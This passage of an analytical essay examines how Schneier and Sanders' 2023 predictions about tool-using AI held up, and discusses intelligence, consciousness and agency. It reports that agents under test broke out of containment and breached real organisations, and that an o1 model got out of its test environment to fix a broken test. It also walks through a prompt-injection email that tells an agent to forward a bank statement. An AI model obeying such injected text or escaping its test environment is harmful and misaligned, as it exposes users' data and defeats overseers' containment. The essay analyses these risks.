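Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness alone probably does not explain them.

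Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had their own answers to compare them with. The contrast with Bun also has several possible causes, since Bun's agents had a newer model, 55 times the model budget and an expert's constant attention. Still, these results fit the idea that agents do better when they have a clear test. Bun's agents could see from a failing test what was wrong, but when a reviewer called an experiment unconvincing, the research agents had to work out what would be convincing.

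### The predictions of 2023

Schneier and Sanders made several predictions that are specific enough to compare with events.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Place orders | Borne out |
| Use a keyboard and cursor | Borne out |
| Delegate tasks to people | Partly borne out |
| Improve their own code | Partly borne out |
| Retrain themselves to answer a question | Not borne out in ordinary use |
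| Carry out multi-step fraud | Partly borne out |

OpenAI's January 2025 announcement *Introducing Operator* presented an agent product that could order groceries through an ordinary website. The agent asked the user for approval before submitting an order and had the user take over to enter payment details, so it had less freedom than the agent in the pizza example.

The repost on Schneier on Security also predicts that a model could use a keyboard and cursor as a person would, and so run any program its user does. *OSWorld 2.0* covers software for music, video editing, science and office work, and finds that basic control of the screen is no longer the main obstacle. As predicted, agents can operate these programs, but they often fail to finish long jobs with them.

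Schneier and Sanders imagined a model posting questions to Reddit or hiring people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small office shop and could email people to request physical work such as restocking. This delegation was limited because the organisers had arranged for those people to help. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often failed at the simpler task of asking their own user a question.

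Self-improvement has gone further, but people still direct it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week METR investigation, published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, largely as a research assistant. Employees using the best internal model informally reported being about 12 times as productive, but the measured acceleration is much smaller.

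The Bun project is a more literal example. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, runs on Bun, so Claude rewrote part of the software that runs it, though its weights did not change. The 2023 essay also imagined a model that would search academic databases and then retrain itself before answering a question about an obscure point of Roman law. Ordinary agents do the search but don't retrain themselves.

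The closest match to the fraud in the essay is an experiment in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024), which connected a language model to a voice and a browser and had it attempt common telephone scams on researchers who played cooperative victims. The model succeeded in about 36% of attempts. Criminals have also used agents in real operations with many steps. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In both cases people chose the crime, while the model in the essay puts the whole scheme together.

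### Why some tools are more dangerous together

The essay's warning about combining tools has held up better than some of its predictions. According to the essay, tools for looking things up, calculating or reading sensors carry "a modicum of risk", tools that send messages to other people or control physical objects carry much more, and combining the two groups "amplifies the risks of each". In 2023 this was mostly intuition, but prompt injection is a precise mechanism for it.

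In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. This works because the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool results all reach the model as tokens in one context. The harness can label a web page as tool output, and training can teach the model to distrust instructions there, but neither separates instructions from information as strictly as ordinary software can.

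Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and a stranger has sent an email telling the agent to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The theft can succeed only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

This particular theft is impossible if any one of the three is missing. Adding up the risks of the separate tools would therefore give zero, even though an agent with all three may be quite easy to rob. This is an interaction effect, and the extra output is harm. Even a low failure rate may not be enough protection. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that reads 1,000 independent attacks has a 63% chance of falling for at least one.

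Removing an agent's access to private data, untrusted text or an outgoing channel does not make it safe in general. An agent with no private data could still send abusive messages on a stranger's instructions, and one with no outgoing channel could delete its user's files. The three are also hard to separate. A browser brings in untrusted text and can send information out, since even a request for a web page can contain data. A command line with internet access may supply all three at once. General-purpose tools are hard to secure because they can do so many things, which is also why they are so useful.

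Schneier and Sanders suggested requiring a verified person to approve sensitive transactions, even though approval causes delays. This helps with a few large payments, but someone who has to approve hundreds of routine messages a day may stop reading them.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, agents being tested reached real computers outside the tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

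These agents were taking tests of hacking skill, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would attack anyone. They are better evidence about containment, because the companies running the tests had expert staff and strong reasons to keep the agents inside the test environment, and their precautions still failed. The incidents also show that an agent can have more outgoing access than its operators meant to give it.

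The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such incidents by calling for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed.

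## Does the claim depend on whether the system is intelligent or conscious?

Schneier and Sanders' phrase "either way" could mean that people can measure how capable an agent is without first deciding whether it is intelligent or conscious. It could also mean that the agent would be equally capable whether or not it was intelligent or conscious. The first can be true even if the second is false, just as a nurse can measure a fever without knowing whether an infection is causing it.

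We can measure what an agent does without deciding whether it is intelligent or conscious. When Sumner ran Bun's 60,624 tests on the translated program, he did not need a theory of intelligence to read the results. It is much harder to show that the agent's capability does not in fact depend on intelligence or consciousness. That would mean comparing the agent with a copy that differs only in lacking one or the other, and nobody can run that comparison. To predict how the copy would do, we have to say what intelligence and consciousness are and what, if anything, they contribute.

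Measurement also can't support a forecast, and Schneier and Sanders were making one in 2023. Suppose someone at the time gave agents a 90% chance of becoming vastly more capable if models were truly intelligent and a 20% chance if they were not, and thought the two possibilities equally likely. Their forecast would be 55%, and learning whether models were truly intelligent would have moved it to either 90% or 20%. Results from 2026 make that question irrelevant for the tasks that testers have tried, but the answer can still affect what we should expect on other tasks.

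### Intelligence as success or as efficiency

Some definitions make intelligence and capability nearly the same thing. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give a formula for a definition they had put into words in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

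where π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a five-bit description has a weight of 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. If a calculator raises an agent's expected reward there from 0.2 to 0.8, it adds 0.6/32, or about 0.019, to the agent's intelligence.

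A system that becomes broadly more capable with tools therefore becomes more intelligent by definition, so the claim about capability is not independent of intelligence. The calculator could be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. If it is part of the environment, giving it to the model leaves the model's Υ unchanged, because the sum already includes environments with calculators in them. But a model that uses tools well still scores higher than one that does not, so on either view a broadly capable tool user cannot have little intelligence.

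Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it from a large sample of simulated environments. A high score on one narrow test is not enough because, as they note, a collection of special-purpose algorithms might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, separates intelligence from skill. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required. Suppose two agents each issue 90 of 100 refunds correctly,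 but one trained on a million earlier refunds while the other read the manual and practised on ten. They are equally capable, but the second is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

On this definition, a developer can make an agent more capable without making it more intelligent, by training it on more tool calls or giving it a tool that already contains the solution. Capability is therefore independent of intelligence in fact for any task the developer can prepare for, but not for unfamiliar tasks, where the agent has to learn the skill as it works. Reading (c), that the gain from a simple tool is disproportionately broad and large, covers some unfamiliar tasks. GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games before it could write useful programs for them, so its success is evidence of both capability and efficient learning.

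The choice between definitions depends partly on purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems trivially count as artificial general intelligence, and that Chollet's approach can be so narrow that its tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### The Chinese room with a telephone

Many people think intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and copies out the reply they prescribe. His answers convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is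 not enough for understanding.

Suppose some of the slips that the man in Searle's Chinese room passes out are tool calls, and a clerk outside with a telephone carries them out and passes back the results. The man could then order a pizza without knowing it. If nobody in the room understands the order, the pizza's arrival supports the view that capability does not in fact depend on understanding. A common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand Chinese. If so, the pizza order is not an example of capability without understanding.

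The man would also be too slow for any task with a deadline. A model with 540 billion weights needs about 1.08 trillion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation per second, he would take about 34,000 years to produce a single token. A fast chip following the same rules would finish in time, so his failure has nothing to do with understanding.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. In his example, programmers list every sensible conversation of up to an hour. A machine then finds one that matches what a person has typed so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a clever person, but Block denies that it is intelligent, because it only looks up replies that the programmers devised.

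Legg and Hutter accept that a machine using a gigantic table could get a high score on their measure. If it can solve a huge range of problems, they write, it makes no difference whether it uses a table or a clever algorithm. They answer Searle in much the same way. Understanding matters to them only if it changes what a system can do, and in that case their measure already captures that effect.

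### How large would the table have to be?

A tool-using agent is a harder case for Block's machine than a conversation, because its tools can return results that nobody foresaw. The table needs a row for every possible history of results. If each call can return any of a billion numbers, ten calls have (10⁹)¹⁰ = 10⁹⁰ possible histories. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the table could not exist even with one row per atom. Web pages would require far more rows, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, though nearly all of them are gibberish.

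In principle, a complete table could still handle unforeseen results, because it would have a row for every possible one. But its builders would have to put a sensible next action in each row, including the rows for tomorrow's news and for error messages from programs that nobody has written yet. A table small enough to build would have no row for most results, and the agent would get stuck at the first result without one.

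Real models are far too small to work like the complete table. A model with 540 billion weights of 16 bits each stores about 8.6 trillion bits. If it responds well to most of the results a tool can return, it must be working out responses from parts of the text instead of looking up whole replies. Long addition works this way, because the rules for adding a single column apply to numbers of any length. Even a small table can be powerful if a system keeps reusing it, as in Schuurmans' simulation of a universal computer.

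This gives people who care about inner process a better argument than the thought experiment alone. Block's machine shows that capability is logically independent of how a system works, but any physically possible agent needs some way of reusing what it has stored to be broadly capable. Legg and Hutter mention a related proposal by David Dowe. He would extend the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation, to require a compressed representation of the subject. That would exclude a giant table, but a system could pass using a compact process that still isn't intelligent in Block's sense.

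### When a lack of understanding would show

Understanding may matter most when something changes. A clerk who knows why a refund needs an order number can cope with a redesigned form, while one who has memorised which boxes to fill in may not. Houliston and colleagues' small networks differed in the same way. Some had memorised facts, while others had learned to query new databases. Testing them only on the original facts could have missed the difference.

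If language models lack understanding, we should expect them to fail when the tools, the wording or the goal are unfamiliar. Such failures would show that capability depends on understanding, since a model with understanding would do better. We could still measure a model's capability without knowing whether it understands, but only if the tests included enough unfamiliar situations.

This argument conflicts with the Chinese room, where the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A critic who says that models can succeed at everything without understanding cannot also predict failures from a lack of understanding. Legg and Hutter press this point, saying it is not clear to them how to define "understanding" if it has no measurable effects.

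Their answer works better for their formula than for real tests. Υ adds up performance in every environment, while a benchmark can sample only a small part of what an agent might have to do. Two agents with the same score on 100 tasks may do very differently on the next one. Knowing how each agent works could help predict which will fail, so even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to study it.

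### Two meanings of "conscious"

In 1995, Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste a pizza. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that pops into someone's head, which the person can describe and reason about, with the adjustments the brain makes to their posture without their noticing.

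Tool use is closely tied to access consciousness, because an agent can choose tools in light of earlier results only if those results are available to guide its next action. For example, an agent that finds a file missing must be able to use that fact to decide to search for it. Information that controls an action is not always access-conscious, since a thermostat also acts on information. But the more flexible the reasoning a task requires, the less plausible it is that an agent could do it without something like access consciousness.

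The case that the claim does not in fact depend on conscious experience is stronger than the same case for intelligence. What an agent does next depends on its inputs and its functional organisation, meaning its internal states, what causes them and what they cause. Whether it completes a task depends on what it does and how the world responds. Two agents with the same organisation in the same circumstances therefore have the same chance of success, even if only one has experiences.

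For a language model, the first step of this argument is fairly secure. The weights, the context and the random numbers that software uses to pick tokens determine every token the model writes, and the calculation has no separate term for experience. It is unclear whether two agents could have the same organisation while only one had experiences. On theories that tie consciousness to living tissue, a computer could lack experience and be just as good at ordering pizza. But if the right organisation always comes with experience, removing the experience would require changing the organisation, which could also change what the agent can do.

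### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, gives the most detailed account of why the organisation might matter. It holds that most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes that run in parallel and without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to many of these processes at once. The workspace has limited capacity, so a person concentrating on one thing can fail to notice somebody walking past in a gorilla suit.

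In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed the theory, write that the entry of information into the workspace is what people call being conscious of it, "nothing more, nothing less". A conscious machine would need such a workspace and the ability to monitor itself, for example by detecting its own errors. If they are right, consciousness consists in the kind of organisation that supports flexible control, and an agent without that organisation would be less capable. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* argues more generally that various theories of the function of consciousness imply specific cognitive abilities.

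In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of something similar in Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The repost on Schneier on Security had described a hypothetical model that could use tools to examine its own internals and explain its answers, but in this study people did the examining. They looked for internal activity that makes the model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. At each layer, they measured how small changes in activity affected later output and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts, which gave a pattern of activity for each token. They call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space, and it accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in activity at any layer.

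The researchers had selected these patterns only for their connection to speech, but the model also used them in reasoning it did not write out. When asked to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model activated the pattern for "spider" without writing the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

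Another experiment separated flexible from automatic work. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
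| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether it switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage, and the model still detected it after the swap. So the model needed the J-space to answer questions about the language, but not to write Spanish or detect French.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly, removing the ten strongest patterns at each token across a range of layers. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell from almost perfect to near zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer standard multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

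None of the 14 kinds of task in this experiment involved tools. If the results carry over to tool use, an agent with its J-space suppressed could still write a familiar tool call in the right format but would be worse at planning an unfamiliar combination of tools. In a follow-up that Dehaene and Naccache describe, the researchers asked the model to avoid naming something that a passage strongly implied, such as France. Removing the relevant pattern from the earlier layers of the J-space made the model about five times as likely to name the thing anyway, but hardly affected its ability to name it when asked. An agent told not to use its usual tool may need the same kind of control.

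### What the experiments leave open

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and they do not claim that it reproduces the full workspace the theory describes in the brain. They did not find clearly separate specialised processors, and information in the model moves forward through the layers instead of circulating in loops. Their method can miss concepts that have no single-token name, and they say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

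They also found that suppressing the J-space made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. It did the same to the model's descriptions of other people's experiences, so the result may be better evidence of how the model writes about experience than of whether it has any.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it invited the published commentaries. Dehaene and Naccache also had a stake, since the results support a theory they helped build. According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an openly available model, which makes those findings more credible.

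They conclude that Claude has many of the features that, on a functional view, point to some degree of consciousness. They also list large differences from people. Claude has no body, its weights keep no memory of a conversation, and it probably has no sense of being the same self over time. A person without lasting memory would struggle with a long project, but an agent can keep notes in a file, so a difference that matters for consciousness may have little effect on capability.

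Even if the theory is right about people, a workspace may be only one way to achieve flexible control. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that it could be a universal solution that brains and machines converge on. The evidence for that is thin, because language models learn from human-written text and may have picked up human habits of thought from it. The mathematics result shows that written steps can partly replace silent reasoning. A defender of the theory could reply that the written text has become part of the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model may extend its workspace by writing text and reading it back. But if notes and tool results can all count as workspace, it becomes much harder to find a capable agent without one, which makes the theory harder to test.

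The experiments also cannot show that a workspace is consciousness, because the theory assumes it. Dehaene and Naccache expect some critics to argue that Claude has a workspace but obviously has no experience, so the theory must be wrong. They reply that the supposed mystery of experience will fade as scientists explain how the brain processes conscious information, and that human consciousness may itself be partly an illusion. Their critics could accept every measurement that Gurnee and colleagues made and still disagree. Both sides would also expect Claude to complete the same number of tasks, so its success with tools cannot settle which side is right.

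## Does the claim depend on whether the system has agency?

Of the three properties that Schneier and Sanders set aside, agency is the hardest to separate from tool use. A system that picks a tool, reads the result and changes its plan already behaves somewhat like an agent, though whether it is one depends on the definition of agency.

### Four senses of agency

Minimal agency is the least demanding sense of the term. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of an agenda, which a designer may have built in. The system's actions must also affect what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies because turning on the heating changes the temperature it measures next. A payroll program does not, because it runs once, stops until somebody calls it again, and normally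 doesn't affect its own later input.

Whether a system is an agent under their definition also depends on its surroundings. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. Similarly, a language model that answers one question and stops is much like the payroll program, but the same weights running in a loop with a command line form an agent. Tools can therefore give minimal agency to a system that lacked it.

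A system has corrective agency if it chooses actions by their expected results and changes course when the actual results differ. The agent that repaired the averaging function in the first section had corrective agency, because it would have opened a different file if that file had appeared in the error message instead. A thermostat does not choose actions this way, because it has one fixed response to each reading.

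The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a third sense, attributed agency, on prediction. His "intentional stance" means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves better by asking which would help it win than by tracing its circuits. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts its behaviour.

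Full agency means acting for reasons of one's own. Someone who orders a pizza because they are hungry has such a reason, but a language model agent that orders one because its user asked may not. Philosophers disagree about what an agent would need in order to have reasons of its own.

| Sense | Calculator answering a call | Fixed script | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal: senses and acts over time | No | Sometimes | Yes |
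| Corrective: chooses by expected results and adjusts | No | Only as its programmer foresaw | Yes |
| Attributed: beliefs and desires predict it best | No | Rarely | Often |
| Full: acts for its own reasons | No | No | Disputed |

A coding agent's goal is often the best guide to what it will do next, because nobody can read its billions of weights the way they can read a script's code. For a script, reading the code usually predicts its behavior better than attributing beliefs and desires to it.

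### Has premise 2 already assumed agency?

Premise 2 was that a model can choose the tools that suit a task and combine them. That is close to a definition of corrective agency, so anyone who accepts it also accepts that the system has agency in this sense. Premise 4, that nobody needs to settle whether the system has agency, can therefore only be about stronger senses of agency.

Attributed agency is also hard to avoid. If an agent gets programs to pass their tests under all sorts of conditions, an observer can predict much of its behaviour from that goal. Such predictions fail mainly when the agent is bad at the task. For example, an agent with the goal of asking Alex Turner a question renamed its own account "Alex Turner", which nobody could have guessed from the goal. The claim therefore doesn't depend on full agency, but a broadly capable tool user will have most of what the weaker senses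 of agency require.

Schneier and Sanders could reply that they left open whether language models have agency, but their prediction of greater capability was about AIs. A network that only assigns probabilities to the next token may have no agency, even if the model and harness together do. This distinction makes their wording consistent, but the system's capability may still depend on its agency.

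How serious the objection is depends on how much of the gain comes from the model choosing each step in light of the last one. Some of the gain does not come from these choices. A single search can be enough for short factual questions, and in one test described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B did better when researchers made it search every time than when it decided for itself. Theory shows that repeated calls can achieve what a single call cannot, but it does not show that the model has to choose those calls itself.

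Suppose a bug appeared somewhere in the last 1,000 versions of a program and has remained ever since. A list of tests drawn up in advance has to include all 999 versions before the latest, which is already known to be broken. A search that starts in the middle and picks each version based on the last result needs only ten tests, or 99% fewer, because each one halves the possibilities. But a script of a few lines can run that search. A model has to choose the steps only when nobody has written a rule for choosing them.

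### Fixed workflows and free agents

In a fixed workflow, an ordinary program decides which step comes next and calls the model to carry out some of the steps, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next. *RepairAgent* (2024) similarly distinguishes a model that plans its own actions from one that a hard-coded algorithm queries. Comparing the two designs on the same tasks with the same model and tools should show how much letting the model choose the steps affects performance.

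The best-known early result favoured the fixed design. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) repaired software in three phases without letting the model choose the next action. To find the fault, it showed the model a tree of the project's files and asked which looked suspicious, then showed it outlines of those files, and then the code of the most likely parts. The model next wrote several possible repairs. Finally, the system had the model write tests that reproduced the fault, ran them with the project's existing tests, and used the results to pick a repair.

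Agentless fixed 96 of 300 real faults (32%) at an average cost of $0.70, the best result of any open-source system at the time. Xia and colleagues argued that agents that chose their own steps did worse because the models used tools imprecisely, had too many possible actions, and could not filter out misleading feedback, so one wrong step could spoil the rest of a run of 30 or 40 turns. But the competing agents did not all use the same model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design.

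The fixed design also included correction. It tried several repairs, and an ordinary program chose one based on test results, using a rule that people had written. The whole system had corrective agency in that limited sense, although the model never decided what to do next.

Later systems kept parts of the design. *PatchPilot* (2025) kept the three-step search for the fault because it was more stable than asking for the exact lines at once, but gave the model tools to look further. *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) still used a simplified version of the design to train and test a model on software repair. By then, agents that chose their own steps and had only a command line were solving more than 70% of a different set of repair tasks, so the 2024 result mostly reflects the weaknesses of models at the time.

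Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, made a more controlled comparison. They built fixed workflows for 19 tasks and gave a free loop the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the same tools. Some of these were "pseudo-tools", which pass part of the problem to another call to a language model. A third version answered in a single call without tools. These are the scores on six of the tasks, with the cost of 100 problems:

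| Task | Fixed | Free | No tools | Cost, fixed | Cost, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Naming shapes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 | $0.63 | $2.40 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | $0.13 | $0.29 |
| Questions on financial reports (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
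| Work with medical records (MedAgentBench) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | $0.64 | $0.65 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude from their experiments that fixed workflows are generally cheaper and more accurate than a free loop. The workflows were cheaper on all six tasks, and the free loop cost nearly three times as much overall. The accuracy results were less clear, since the free loop scored higher on four tasks and the workflows' better average (0.71 against 0.65) comes entirely from FinQA. On the shapes and penguins tasks, the model did best with no tools, so splitting up the problem probably did more harm than good.

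The workflows were also better prepared. The researchers wrote and improved them on practice problems over about six weeks, while the free loop ran on a default prompt. A good workflow contains its designers' knowledge of which steps a task needs, so its score reflects their planning as well as the model's ability.

A model can do this planning too. In another part of the work, the researchers had a strong model use records of successful earlier runs to write workflows as Python programs. These learned workflows generally did better than the ones the researchers had built by hand. In such a system, a model still chooses the steps, but it does so beforehand, while writing the program.

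### When does freedom help?

Freedom to choose its own actions helped the system much more when it had to find out what was wrong. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) added errors to five published analyses written in the statistical language R to produce 130 broken versions. A repair counted only if it restored the original results. In the fixed design, software ran the analysis, sent the model the code and error messages, and ran the corrected version, repeating this cycle up to five times. Two coding agents with the same model, Qwen3-Coder, could instead open any file, edit it and rerun the analysis for up to 20 minutes.

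On the hardest cases, where functions or whole pieces of the logic were missing, the agents did better by 15.0 and 27.9 percentage points. Feedback alone does not explain the gap, because the fixed design also gave the model feedback after every attempt. Shah and colleagues found that giving the fixed design more background, such as the text of the publication and the supporting code, helped most on the same kind of case, so part of the agents' advantage was probably that they could choose what to look at and find this material themselves. The looser limit on attempts may also have helped.

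Adding more fixed steps does not seem to have the same effect. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) added a second search to a fixed workflow for answering questions. The score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose only from 0.1625 to 0.1698, while running time nearly doubled. Adding a step to verify the answer did worse and used more resources. Only some questions needed the extra step, and the workflow had no way to distinguish them. The paper proposes a controller that chooses steps one at a time, so its authors had a reason to look for this weakness.

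The freedom to work out what the user wants is less useful to an agent. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent the same 12 office tasks with either brief instructions or detailed ones that specified files and formats. The agent passed more checkpoints with the detailed instructions, at about the same cost.

These comparisons suggest that a fixed workflow is enough when its designer can foresee the steps, and that an agent does better when the right step depends on something the designer did not foresee. A tool may produce a large gain on one familiar task without the model making any choices. Under reading (c), however, the gain is also broad, and that breadth depends heavily on corrective agency. Somebody has to write a workflow for each kind of task, while an agent with a command line can attempt thousands of tasks that nobody has prepared for.

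### Services or agents?

An older debate about advanced AI concerns the same choice on a larger scale. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very broad capability does not require a single agent with its own goals. It could come from a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is a translation system, which might need to know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering but would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another.

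Such services can be agents in the weaker senses. Drexler treats agents as one class of service and expects many useful agents to have stable, limited tasks. The translation of Bun fits his description quite well, because the agents had a fixed job and stopped when it was done. He thinks agents that pursue open-ended goals and keep modifying themselves are unnecessary. If he is right, AI systems can become vastly more capable without anything like full agency, as Schneier and Sanders supposed.

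Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues for giving AI systems the freedom to act. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. People often contrast the essay with Drexler's report, which came after Karnofsky's proposal. Branwen calls a system like the one Karnofsky proposed a "tool AI" because it only informs people.

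His economic argument is that people want the result, not advice on how to get it, and that waiting for a person is slow. If a person's decisions take up half the time a process needs, even an infinitely fast AI system can only make the process twice as fast. As AI systems get faster, the pressure to remove the person grows.

Branwen also argues that a system free to act will be better at finding answers, because it can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and what to look up next. He cites results showing that a learner that picks its own examples can sometimes reach the same accuracy with far fewer. If a learner that takes examples as they come needs about 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε, one that picks its own may need only about log(1/ε), as in the search for the faulty version.

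Finally, he offers what he calls a trivial proof that a system that can act should do at least as well as one that cannot, because it can also choose not to act. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds the condition that the system has learned when to stop acting. Many of the language models in earlier sections had not learned this, and they lost accuracy by calling calculators they did not need. Lin and Xu's theorem about tools relied on a similar assumption and had the same weakness.

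Branwen and Drexler disagree less than their titles suggest, because an agent can choose its own steps within a bounded task. The harder question is whether the system will stay within those bounds. Drexler writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler's later statement that he did not mean to disregard concerns about agents.

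*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is a good example of corrective agency, since the model found an unplanned way to finish the job, but it does not show that the model had its own reason to finish it.

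### Do language agents have goals?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. In a 2023 article on language models, he argues that AI has separated the ability to complete a task from the need to be intelligent. This supports much of what Schneier and Sanders wrote, since it allows capability to grow without intelligence. But Floridi holds that AI systems do have agency, so his view separates capability from intelligence but not from agency.

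Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, also philosophers, go further in a 2023 paper on language agents, by which they mean systems that combine a language model with written memories, goals and plans. They argue that such a system can have real beliefs and desires because its written records play the same role as a person's beliefs and desires, combining to produce plans that lead to actions. For example, if the records list a party as a goal and the café as free on Friday, the agent starts inviting people for Friday.

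Written goals do not always control behaviour. In one experiment on tool overuse, Llama 3.3 70B often wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. A sceptic can also say that the goal belongs to whoever wrote it into the prompt. That is a reason to deny the agent full agency, but it does not change what the agent can do, since it may organise a party equally well whether the goal is its own or its user's.

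An agent with its own goals could even be less useful, since it would finish fewer of its user's tasks if it sometimes preferred its own projects. The experiments on tool use don't require full agency, and buyers would have little reason to want it.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

In the repost on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders write that the law is largely able to hold people accountable for misdeeds. They see the difficulty as stopping people from shifting their responsibilities to "artificial third parties".

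This position does not require proof that AI systems lack agency. In many legal systems, a pizzeria can be liable as the employer if its courier runs somebody over during a delivery, even though the courier is a full agent with their own reasons. The same principle could make a company liable for its software. Even if some AI agents were shown to act for their own reasons, the people who deployed them could remain responsible too.

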